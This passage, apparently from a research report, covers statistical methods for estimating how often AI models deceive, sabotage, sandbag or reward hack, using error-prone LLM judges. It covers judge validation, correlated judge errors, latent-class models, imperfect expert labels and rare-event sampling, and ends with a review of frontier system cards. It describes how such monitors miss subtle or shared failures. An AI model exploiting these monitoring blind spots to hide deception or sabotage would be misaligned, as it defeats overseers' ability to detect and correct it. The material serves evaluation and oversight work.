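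The best test of the objection is to compare staged and natural failures of the same kind, but METR's headline figures cover different kinds. At a false-positive rate of 5%, METR's best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking, which was mostly natural, and 78% of sandbagging, which was mostly staged. This gap could reflect the difference in behaviour rather than whether the failures were staged, so the figures neither support nor refute the objection.

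### Matching, stratifying and checking

An evaluator can reduce these problems by making the external set more like the main set. Simple steps include showing the judge the same parts of every transcript and using the same kinds of task. Epidemiologists also adjust validation data after collecting them. *Calibrating validation samples when accounting for measurement error in intervention studies* proposes this for trials that rely on self-reported diet, and Ross, Cole and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging External Validation Data*, address systematic differences between the external data and the main sample.

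Lee and colleagues suggest *stratifying* for differences that are visible in every transcript. This means estimating the judge's error rates separately in each group, correcting each group, and combining the results. In the example with short and long transcripts, stratifying would restore the correct average of 0.1% but make the estimate noisier. With 400 short and 100 long external non-failures, the standard error of the false-positive rate would rise from 0.25 to 0.46 percentage points, because the 100 long transcripts have to represent half of the main set.

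Severity is harder to match because the evaluator can see it only in failures experts have confirmed. Suppose 40 of the 50 failures in the main set are blatant and 10 are subtle, and the judge catches 95% of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Its overall sensitivity is 0.8, as before. An external set of 96 blatant and 4 subtle failures would give a sensitivity of 0.92, and the corrected failure rate would be 0.087%.

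The evaluator can do better by having experts grade the severity of the failures among the main set's flags. On average, they would find 38 blatant failures and 2 subtle ones. Dividing each count by the matching sensitivity gives 38/0.95 = 40 and 2/0.2 = 10, which recovers all 50 failures. This method requires many more than 4 subtle external failures, but the evaluator can collect or write those deliberately.

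The method is fragile for kinds of failure that the judge often misses. It counts each subtle failure the judge catches as five, so catching one more or one fewer changes the estimated total by a tenth. About 11% of the time, the judge would catch none of the 10 subtle failures, and the evaluator would count only the blatant ones. If the judge could not detect subtle failures at all, reweighting could not correct for them.

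A small set of natural failures can test whether the sensitivity measured on staged failures is too high. If the judge catches 95% of staged failures but only 7 of 10 natural ones, the difference is unlikely to be chance, since a judge with 95% sensitivity would do that badly only about 1% of the time. But a test this small misses many real differences. If the true sensitivity to natural failures were 80%, a test on ten would detect the drop only about a third of the time at the 5% significance level, while a test on forty would detect it about 92% of the time. HackBench and MALT have 41 and 103 natural cases of reward hacking, so a test on forty is feasible for reward hacking, though not yet for severe sandbagging.

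The natural failures have to come from a search that did not depend on the judge, such as a random sample, user reports or a check of anomalous scores. METR learned from such searches that its monitors had missed a few obvious cases of reward hacking.

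## What repeated error-prone labels can and cannot reveal

With repeated measures, an evaluator would not need gold labels, and in Agami's simulation they worked about as well as true values when the readings were good. That result depends on the kind of error in the readings. A judge makes a different kind of error, so an evaluator learns much less from several verdicts on one transcript than from several readings of one person's exposure.

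### Why two readings are enough for blood pressure

*Does Timing Matter?* (Sherlock, Boon and colleagues, 2026) gives repeated blood-pressure readings as an example of classical error, the kind in Agami's simulation. Suppose researchers take two readings from each of many people. The readings have a variance of 125 across people, and the difference between one person's two readings has a variance of 50. The error variance is half of that, or 25, which leaves 100 for real variation between people. From three quantities in the data (the average reading, the variance and the spread between repeats), researchers can find the three unknowns (the true average, the true variance and the error variance).

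The calculation assumes that the errors average zero. If a blood pressure cuff reads 10 points too high on everyone, the difference between a person's two readings stays the same, so repeats cannot reveal the error. An epidemiologist who wants only the slope of a straight-line regression can tolerate this, because adding 10 to every reading leaves the slope unchanged. But a failure rate is an average of labels, so if the label errors don't average zero, the estimated rate is off by their average.

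### Why two verdicts are not

When a judge labels the same item repeatedly, its errors cannot average zero, because it can only err by missing a failure or by flagging a non-failure. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the average error of the judge in the running example is −0.2 on a failure and +0.005 on a non-failure. Averaging many independent verdicts on one failure would therefore give about 0.8, not 1.

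Suppose the judge scores the 50,000 transcripts twice, with independent errors each time. On average, both runs flag 33 transcripts, exactly one run flags 513, and neither flags the other 49,454. The evaluator sees only these counts, and each row of the following table reproduces them exactly:

| Failure rate θ | Sensitivity s | False-positive rate α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 100% | 0.52% |
| 0.10% | 80% | 0.50% |
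| 5.1% | 11% | 0% |

Every failure rate between 0.06% and 5.1% is also consistent with the data, given suitable values of s and α. More transcripts would not narrow this range, because they would not supply the missing equation.

The counts set a minimum on the number of errors. When two verdicts on the same transcript disagree, one of them is wrong, so 513 disagreements mean at least 513 errors among the 100,000 verdicts. The actual number is about 520. If the second run had copied the first, there would still be about 520 errors but no disagreements, so the minimum would be zero.

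### Counting unknowns and frequencies

*Latent-class models* estimate error rates without gold labels. They treat the truth about each item as a hidden category and fit the rates that best explain the observed verdicts. A unique answer requires at least as many independent observed frequencies as unknowns. Each judge adds two unknowns, s and α, and each set of transcripts adds its own failure rate. With k judges, there are 2ᵏ possible verdict patterns. Their shares add up to 1, so each set supplies 2ᵏ − 1 independent frequencies.

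| Design | Unknowns | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 3 | 1 |
| One judge, two runs | 3 | 2 |
| Two judges, one set | 5 | 3 |
| Two judges, two sets | 6 | 6 |
| Three judges, one set | 7 | 7 |

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same count for three diagnostic tests in one population. The design with two tests in two populations comes from Hui and Walter, who published it in 1980. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists its three conditions:

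- The populations have different rates of disease.
- Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations.
- The tests are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the true status of an animal is known, an error by one test makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely.

An evaluator could apply the design by having two judges score both the main set and an earlier evaluation with a higher failure rate. The rates must differ because otherwise the second set would only repeat the label frequencies of the first. The method also assumes that each judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, which is the transportability assumption. It therefore avoids the need for gold labels but keeps the main weakness of external validation.

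Enough frequencies do not guarantee a unique answer. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* points out that two mirror-image solutions usually fit equally well. In the running example, the mirror image has a failure rate of 99.9% and judges that flag 0.5% of failures. An evaluator can reject that solution as absurd.

Conditional independence is harder to check. With three judges and one set, the model has seven unknowns and the data provide only seven frequencies, which leaves no information for testing the model. It can fit perfectly even if the assumption is false.

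If the assumption were true, three judges would be very informative. If all three had the same error rates as the judge in the running example, at least two of them would flag about 45 of the 50 failures but only about 4 of the 49,950 non-failures. Counting majority verdicts would then give a failure rate of 0.097% without any gold labels.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene published the best-known latent-class method for human raters in 1979, and researchers now use it for language-model judges. It multiplies the judges' separate error probabilities together, which is valid only under conditional independence. The usual algorithm has four steps:

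1. Start with rough values for θ and for each judge's s and α, for example by treating the majority verdict as the truth.
2. Use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that each transcript is a failure, given its verdicts.
3. Treat these probabilities as fractional gold labels, and recalculate θ, s and α from them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

With the correct rates and three independent judges, step 2 gives a transcript with three flags a 99.98% probability of being a failure. The probability is 84% with two flags and 0.6% with one.

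With only two judges on one set, the Dawid–Skene method cannot determine a unique answer from the verdicts alone, but researchers can add outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models that classified code comments, using starting values from 400 human gold labels and a prior that favours accurate classifiers. The result depends partly on those choices.

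### When judges share false alarms

Suppose two judges score the main set, each with s = 0.8 and α = 0.005. Each raises about 250 false alarms. If their errors are independent, about one non-failure gets a flag from both. If half of each judge's false alarms fall on the same transcripts, about 125 do.

| | Failures | Non-failures, independent errors | Non-failures, half of false alarms shared |
|---|---|---|---|
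| Both judges flag | 32 | 1 | 125 |
| One judge flags | 16 | 497 | 250 |
| Neither flags | 2 | 49,452 | 49,575 |

If the judges' errors are independent, their agreement is strong evidence of failure, since 32 of the 33 transcripts with two flags are failures. If the judges share errors, 157 transcripts get two flags and only 32 of them are failures. A latent-class model that assumes independent errors can account for that much agreement only by treating most of the 157 as failures.

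An evaluator who correctly put the sensitivity at 0.8 would get a failure rate of 0.49%, nearly five times the true rate. Choosing another sensitivity would not correct the estimate, because every solution that assumes independence and equally accurate judges has a failure rate between 0.31% and 1.07%, a range that no longer includes the true 0.1%.

Adding a third judge makes the estimate unique but does not guarantee that it is correct. If the third judge raises the same 125 false alarms as the other two and all other errors are independent, the Dawid–Skene model gives a failure rate of 0.34%, a sensitivity of 96% and a false-positive rate of 0.25%. The model fits the counts perfectly but greatly overstates the judges' accuracy, because it treats their shared false alarms as correctly detected failures.

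Shared misses instead lower the estimated failure rate. Suppose three judges catch the same 40 failures and miss the same 10, and their false alarms are independent. The model then estimates a sensitivity of 100% and a failure rate of 0.08%, because the verdicts don't distinguish the 10 missed failures from harmless transcripts.

### Rerunning one judge

Repeated runs of one judge measure only its random variation. If the judge mistakes a certain kind of harmless transcript for a failure, it will probably do so again on the next run. Food diaries have the same problem. According to *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, personality and social influences bias how people report what they eat, and the bias recurs when they fill in another diary.

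How much a judge's verdicts vary depends strongly on the task and on settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At temperature 0, the 16 judges that *Reliability without Validity* tested for consistency had an average test–retest reliability of 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark. At temperature 1, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two small OpenAI models changed their verdicts about 14% of the time on average across 29 tasks. Many tasks had no changes at all, but on one reasoning task GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict 56% of the time.

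*Rating Roulette* (2025) found much lower consistency on MT-Bench. Its steadiest judge there, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. (These studies asked judges to rate or compare ordinary answers. A judge looking for a rare failure may be steadier, since most of its transcripts are plainly harmless.)

Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of responses, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but LLaMA's scores matched human ratings less well. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge but had the third-lowest agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench among 21 judges.

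Rerunning a judge helps identify unstable verdicts, and a majority vote over several runs can remove some random errors. But rerunning a very consistent judge adds almost nothing, because the second run is nearly a copy of the first. Fitting a latent-class model to such runs is misleading, because its hidden category is "transcripts this judge tends to flag", which includes the judge's persistent false alarms and excludes its persistent misses.

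### Using different judges

Different judges can expose each other's peculiarities, provided they do not share them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice questions with two large sets of published answers:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
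| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even across different companies and architectures. Choosing the most accurate models as judges may therefore make the judges' errors less independent.

This measure does not directly apply to yes-or-no verdicts, because two wrong verdicts on the same transcript are always identical. For these verdicts, it matters how often the judges are wrong about the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine language models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority verdict of 100 human annotators as the correct answer.

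The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli estimates how many independent judges would carry as much information by dividing the number of judges by the design effect, with φ as the correlation. For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 *effective votes*. Adding judges cannot raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

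Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Dawid–Skene was slightly less accurate than majority vote on this dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) but slightly more accurate on another.

Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, and human annotators disagree about them too. But ambiguity explains only part of the correlation, which was still 0.44 on 1,000 RewardBench items with fixed correct answers, where the panel was 93% accurate. Shared errors violate the conditional independence assumed by latent-class models, whether they arise because the judges had similar training or because some items are hard for everyone.

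Using a different type of judge does not necessarily solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster alternative. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including overly literal reading and unstated conventions in the scoring rules, but they cannot separate these causes with their data.

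Rare failures require far more independence than any of these studies found. If two judges have the same false-positive rate α and their false alarms have a correlation φ, the chance that both flag a non-failure is

α² + φα(1 − α)

In the running example, Kohli's average correlation would produce about 98 shared false alarms, three times the 32 failures that both judges flag. Even a correlation of 0.01 would produce about 4. Kohli's figure combines all kinds of error on a task where judges are wrong about a third of the time, so it does not predict the correlation between rare false alarms. Given that figure, though, an evaluator would need strong evidence before assuming that correlation is close to zero.

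### Allowing for shared errors

Medical statisticians have known about this problem for decades. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common causes: tests may measure the same biomarker, or they may all miss mild cases. The second cause resembles judges that all miss subtle failures.

Models can include extra terms for errors that judges share, but these add unknowns. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) note in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that the data may then contain too little information for a unique estimate. Three judges form three pairs, and each pair needs one term for failures and another for non-failures. That makes 13 unknowns but only seven independent frequencies of label combinations. With one set of transcripts, it takes at least five judges for the two counts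 to match, at 31 each. Even then, the model ignores errors shared by three or more judges that the pairwise terms don't explain.

Researchers can reduce the number of unknowns by assuming more about the dependence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes models in which a hidden property of each item, such as its difficulty or topic, affects all the judges. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) tests priors that pull the extra terms towards zero when the pattern of dependence is unknown. However, researchers often cannot tell whether such dependence exists (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*).

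Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if errors may depend on each other in any way, the verdicts alone are compatible with every failure rate from 0% to 100%. Each pattern of verdicts could be equally common among failures and non-failures, in which case any failure rate would reproduce the observed frequencies. Assuming that failures receive at least as many flags as non-failures does not narrow this range, because they could still receive equally many.

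Their solution is to bring in limits on the judge's errors from validation data. If sensitivity is at least a and specificity is at least b, then

(q + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ q/a

In the running example, q is 0.58%. An evaluator who could guarantee a sensitivity of at least 70% and a false-positive rate of at most 0.52% would know that θ lies between 0.06% and 0.83%. If the evaluator could guarantee only that the false-positive rate was at most 0.6%, the lower limit would be zero.

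Gold labels on the transcripts that both judges flag give another lower limit. In the example with shared false alarms, experts who reviewed the 157 transcripts with two flags would confirm 32 failures, so θ is at least 0.064%. If they also reviewed the 266 with one flag, they would confirm 48 of the 50 failures, compared with 40 if only one judge had screened the transcripts. A second judge therefore helps find failures even when its agreement with the first proves little.

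Chen and colleagues also measured the errors of three older models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2) on 1,000 comments with expert-adjudicated toxicity labels. All three wrongly flagged the same 4.3% of the non-toxic comments. That is 16 times the 0.27% expected from multiplying their false-positive rates, which assumes independent errors. All three also missed the same 14% of the toxic comments, three times the share expected under independence.

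The same data show why an evaluator should record which judge gave which verdict. Chen and colleagues used each model's own error rates to estimate that between 50% and 71% of comments were toxic. When they used only the number of flags per comment, the range widened to between 35% and 73%, because two flags from accurate models counted the same as two from weak ones.

### When the gold labels are wrong too

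Experts also make labeling errors. The three human raters in the toxicity data missed 14% to 21% of the comments adjudicated as toxic and wrongly marked 7% to 20% of the others as toxic. Experts would make far fewer mistakes on obviously harmless transcripts, but deception and sabotage are hard to judge because they depend on what the model believed or was trying to do. Two experts may agree on every event in a transcript and still disagree about whether it shows a lie or a mistake.

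Choi and colleagues extend their analysis to imperfect human labels. If experts catch a share s_H of failures and wrongly mark a share α_H of non-failures, the Rogan–Gladen correction applies to r, the share of transcripts they mark as failures:

θ = (r − α_H) / (s_H − α_H)

Suppose the experts catch 90% of failures and wrongly mark one non-failure in 1,000. If they read all 50,000 transcripts, they would mark 45 failures correctly and 50 non-failures as failures. The apparent failure rate would be 0.19%, nearly double the true rate of 0.1%, even though the experts' error rate on non-failures would be excellent in most work.

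The experts' errors also distort the judge's apparent accuracy. If their errors are independent of the judge's, the judge flags 36 of the 45 real failures that the experts marked but almost none of the 50 non-failures they marked by mistake, so its sensitivity appears to be 38% instead of 80%. If the judge also flagged all 50 non-failures, its sensitivity would appear to be 91% (86/95). *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes the same general pattern, in which errors in the reference labels tend to make a classifier look worse when they are independent of its own errors and better when the two are strongly correlated.

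Epidemiologists call a flawed reference an *alloyed gold standard*. In the food-diary research, the reference can share errors with the questionnaire it checks, which biases the correction. Expert labels could similarly share the judge's errors if experts saw its verdict and explanation before deciding, so experts should label transcripts without seeing either.

If human error rates are known, and human and judge errors are conditionally independent, Choi and colleagues can recover the judge's true sensitivity and false-positive rate. The correction multiplies the variance of an audit by 1/(s_H − α_H)², which is only 1.24 for the experts in the example. Estimating α_H is a much larger problem, as it is for the judge's false-positive rate, because measuring an error rate of one in 1,000 takes thousands of adjudicated non-failures. If the experts' error rates are unknown, a single label per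 transcript cannot determine θ without further assumptions.

A second expert can remove most of the false positives with little extra work by reviewing only the transcripts that the first marked as failures. If the two err independently, the chance of counting a non-failure as a failure falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million. The experts would then confirm about 40 of the 50 failures and almost no non-failures, for an estimated failure rate of 0.08%. But if both tend to read the same honest mistakes as lies, the second expert will confirm the first expert's errors.

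## Sampling methods that make rare failures easier to observe

The designs so far use transcripts as the model wrote them, so failures stay rare. An evaluator who can run the model can instead generate transcripts from an altered version that fails more often, then correct the failure count for the alteration. The correction is reliable only if the altered version fails in the same ways as the original.

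### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws transcripts from the altered version and gives each one a weight:

weight = probability that the original model writes the transcript / probability that the altered version writes it

To estimate the failure rate, the evaluator adds up the failures' weights and divides by the total number of transcripts drawn. The evaluator can calculate the weights because a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) it generates.

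Suppose a model fails on one prompt 0.1% of the time, in two different forms. Two altered versions both raise the failure rate to 40%:

| | Original | Even version | Weight | Uneven version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, form A | 0.02% | 8% | 0.0025 | 39.9% | 0.0005 |
| Failure, form B | 0.08% | 32% | 0.0025 | 0.1% | 0.8 |
| No failure | 99.9% | 60% | 1.67 | 60% | 1.67 |

A sample of 500 transcripts from the even version contains about 200 failures, and 200 × 0.0025 / 500 gives the true rate of 0.1%. The standard error is about 0.005 percentage points. Reaching that precision with the original model would take about 333,000 transcripts.

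The uneven version produces just as many failures but is far less useful. About 61% of samples of 500 transcripts contain no failure of form B. In those samples, the estimate is about 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate, and the calculated standard error is only about 0.001 percentage points, even though a single failure of form B would raise the estimate to 0.18%. The real standard error is 0.11 percentage points, hardly better than the 0.14 from 500 transcripts from the original model.

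Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts that match these two cases:

variance = (θ²/n) × [(1 − h)/h + D/h]

Here θ is the failure rate on the one prompt, n is the number of transcripts, and h is the share of the altered version's transcripts that are failures. D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the altered version's mix of failures differs from the original's. It is 0 for the even version and about 255 for the uneven one. An evaluator cannot reliably estimate D from the sample, because the failures that would reveal a large D are missing from it. Yang and colleagues warn that evaluators cannot use the observed weights to confirm that the sample covers failures nobody has seen.

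Long transcripts make the problem worse, because a transcript's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the ratio were 1.01 for every token, the weight after 1,000 tokens would be about 21,000. Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion, but they used small models, outputs of at most 50 tokens in their main tests, and simple events such as the appearance of a particular token.

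### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, avoid relying on the weights alone. Their method needs two checkpoints, which are saved versions of one model, such as those before and after safety training. It has three steps:

1. **Amplify.** The difference between the checkpoints' token probabilities defines a path of models. The path continues past the less safe checkpoint to models that fail often.
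2. **Locate.** The researchers sample a small number of transcripts at points along the path, without labelling them, and measure how far each model has moved from the less safe checkpoint. They use this to choose a point where the logarithm of the failure rate should still be rising in a straight line.
3. **Estimate.** They label 1,024 new transcripts from the chosen point and extrapolate back to the checkpoints.

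The extrapolation needs a failure rate and a slope:

log(rate at the checkpoint) = log(rate at the chosen point) − distance × slope

Both come from the same labelled batch. The slope is the average rate at which the log-probabilities of the failing transcripts change along the path, and the researchers can calculate it from the token probabilities.

In one test, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret tokens, and it failed if it used a plain comparison whose running time can leak information. At the chosen point, 124 of 1,024 transcripts (12.1%) were failures, and the safer checkpoint was 5.5 steps away. If the slope were 1.5 per step, the failure rate there would be about 3.2 in 100,000. A slope 10% lower would more than double that rate, so over long distances a small error in the slope can cause a large error in the estimate.

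The researchers compared 41 estimates with direct measurements, some of which took more than 100,000 transcripts. Thirty-seven estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate, at rates down to a few in 100,000. In a related comparison, direct sampling with the same 1,024 labels found no failures for 30 of 49 targets. A factor of three is wide for a safety decision, because a true rate of 0.1% could be estimated as anything from 0.03% to 0.3%.

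The 41 comparisons also leave out some hard cases. They include only targets with at least five failures in the direct count, and they exclude a pair of checkpoints for which ALE's estimates would have been too high by factors of about 11 and 71. The researchers had already taken the direct measurements for that pair when they added the rule that withheld those estimates. All the tests used short pieces of code written by Qwen3-8B, so they don't show how ALE would perform on long agent transcripts.

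ALE builds on Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026), which fitted a line to several labelled points. The thirtyfold reduction in rollouts was for distinguishing prompts on which a model sometimes complied with a harmful request from those on which it never complied in 100,000 attempts. It does not measure how accurately the paper estimated the rates.

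### Steered proposals and weighted ensembles

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) uses importance sampling with a *steered proposal*, a version of the model whose internal activations have been shifted. The method matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The direct estimates used 10,000 samples per prompt, too few to check the method on much rarer failures.

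The main weakness is the one in the uneven example. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it by using the same selection method to choose a model on their own path, without steering. On short expressions, where failures take a single form, importance sampling had a median error of 1.19-fold, against 1.36-fold for ALE, but needed about four times as many labels. Results on longer functions depended on *coverage*, the share of the checkpoint's failing programs that also appeared among the amplified failures. The last two columns show each estimate divided by the direct measurement, so 1 is exact agreement:

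| Coding task | Direct failure rate | Coverage | ALE | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later checkpoint | 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.016 |
| File conversion, later checkpoint | 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.055 |
| Encryption, earlier checkpoint | 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.55 |
| Key size, earlier checkpoint | 0.72% | 100% | 1.21 | 1.01 |

Importance sampling gave accurate estimates when coverage was high, but its estimates were up to 60 times too low when coverage was not high. ALE did better at low coverage, but its close estimate in the first row was based on failures that included none of the programs it was meant to count. Different forms of failure may not become rarer at the same pace. Evaluators also cannot calculate coverage without the large direct sample that these methods are supposed to replace.

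*Weighted ensemble sampling* uses the original model rather than an altered one. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model at intervals and group its unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then copy some responses and drop others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. For example, if a group consists of one response with a weight of 1/1,000, four copies would each have a weight of 1/4,000. The estimate is right on average however they form the groups.

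The method's gains are much smaller. On a story-writing prompt with a toxic-output rate of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best version was 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. Estimates from single runs of 14,336 samples still had a standard deviation 1.6 times the true rate. With random groups, the method was less than a fifth as efficient as direct sampling, and 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero.

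The method has an advantage when evaluators change their definition of a failure. On another prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true failure rate more than sixfold. When they reused the old samples, most versions of their method gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate, while their implementation of the steered-proposal method gave an estimate that was 58% too low.

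### One prompt or a population of prompts

The three methods above estimate the probability that a model fails on one fixed prompt. An evaluation's failure rate θ is the average of this probability over all its prompts, so a precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor estimate of θ.

In the earlier case where 5 of 500 prompts cause all the failures, an evaluator who measured the failure rates of 20 random prompts exactly would still have an 81% chance of missing all five and estimating θ as zero.

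Small changes in wording can also greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a separate model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each. For one request, they estimated that Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording, but a 19% chance with the paraphrase most likely to produce one.

Evaluators can also use importance sampling to choose prompts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) created about 100,000 variants of each of several maths problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b came from variants with the fraction 2/7. The researchers learned which values caused errors, sampled them more often and weighted the results to compensate, which took up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. They knew the correct answer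 and the probability of every variant, whereas evaluators of deception or sabotage usually know neither.

The search for prompts can also fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest outputs, so it returns an estimate of zero. Forecasts that extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in an evaluation to the larger number a model will receive in use have a similar weakness. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, show that one such method typically predicts too many failures, but that this cautious bias is offset if the evaluation misses a rare kind of prompt with a high failure rate.

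### The judge's errors remain

Altering the model does not correct the judge's errors. Suppose the judge from the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, labels the 500 transcripts from the even version. It flags about 160 of the 200 failures, which add 0.08 percentage points to the estimate. It also flags about 1.5 of the 300 non-failures on average, and each of these adds 0.33 percentage points because its weight is 1.67. The average estimate is therefore 0.58%, the same as the uncorrected flagged share in the original example.

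Experts could instead label all 500 transcripts, which would give an accurate estimate for this prompt. They would have to be very careful with the non-failures, however, because marking a single one as a failure would raise the estimate from 0.1% to 0.43%.

Extrapolation is less sensitive to false alarms if the judge's error rates stay the same along the path. In the ALE illustration with a slope of 1.5, the judge from the running example would raise the estimate from 3.2 to about 4.0 in 100,000. If it labelled transcripts from the safer checkpoint directly, it would flag about 500 in 100,000. ALE is less affected because it measures the slope where true failures far outnumber false alarms.

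Reichherzer and colleagues used fixed rules and automated tests instead of a language-model judge, but these can also be wrong. For two of the rarest targets, all 13 failures in the direct counts came from code that loaded the file safely but failed the security test because it did not handle an error as required. An estimate that matched these counts would therefore not have measured the rate of the unsafe behaviour.

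### Amplified failures as external positives

Evaluators could also use amplified failures to measure a judge's sensitivity, by having experts confirm the failures and then calculating the share that the judge flags. This works only if the judge catches amplified failures as often as natural ones. That condition holds if the altered version produces the same mix of failures as the original, which Yang and colleagues call good coverage. If the mix differs, evaluators can restore it by weighting each failure, but only for forms of failure that appear in the sample.

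A mismatch causes less error when estimating the judge's sensitivity than when estimating the failure rate directly. Suppose the judge catches 96% of form A failures and 76% of form B failures, and 80% of the original model's failures overall. If a sample from the uneven version contained only form A, the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 96%. Using that value in the Rogan–Gladen correction would make θ about 17% too low, whereas importance sampling from the same transcripts would make it 80% too low. The error in the correction would be much larger if the judge rarely caught form B. The evaluator would also still need the false-positive rate from the original model's transcripts.

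Amplification may also make transcripts odd in ways unrelated to the failure. *trajectory-judge* (2026) shows how this could mislead an evaluator. The study planted four types of fault that the judge could not have detected, because they left its input unchanged. The judge still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type, because it would have flagged the same runs without the fault. An evaluator should therefore run the judge on the altered version's non-failures as well. If the judge flags many of them, its apparent sensitivity may partly reflect the oddness of the transcripts, and amplified failures would be a poor substitute for natural ones.

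## How published frontier evaluations check their judges

According to Reichherzer and colleagues, developers measure rare failures by brute force. They sample many transcripts, have a judge label each one, and count the failures. How reliable the resulting figure is depends on how well they checked the judge.

Many percentages in a *system card*, the safety document a developer publishes with a new model, are not estimates of a failure rate. OpenAI runs many of its tests on conversations that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Five of its evaluations, however, are meant to estimate how often something rare happens. OpenAI (2024) searched about 100,000 answers from its o1 model series for deception, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar search of conversations representative of real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening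 ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of a mental-health crisis. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers simulated coding work.

| Evaluation | Transcripts | Reported rate | Check on the judge | Gold labels | Missed failures | Validation design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
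| OpenAI, o1 | 102,443 answers to synthetic prompts | 0.17% flagged as deceptive | 92% accuracy | "Small" set of o1-preview outputs, size not given | Not estimated | External, gold labels |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | "Large set" of conversations, size not given | 2.1% flagged as deceptive | Precision 81%, sensitivity 84% | Company dataset, size not given | Sensitivity estimated, rate not corrected | Probably external, gold labels |
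| OpenAI, ChatGPT users | Not given | 0.07% of weekly users (psychosis or mania) | None given with the figures | Over 1,800 expert-reviewed responses, for a different question | Not estimated | None identifiable |
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | About 1.3 million conversations, across four models | 2 to 322 per 100,000 responses, depending on the behaviour | Graders reused from earlier system cards | From those earlier checks | Assumed to be none for new behaviours that occur at least 10 times | External, inherited |
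| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 0.063% flagged as severe | Synthetic misbehaviour | Staged cases | Tested on staged cases, rate not corrected | External, staged failures |

OpenAI calls its validation sets for o1 and GPT-5 "internal" because they belong to the company. In validation design, however, a set is internal only if it is part of the main set, and OpenAI does not describe either set as part of a main set.

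### An accuracy of 92%

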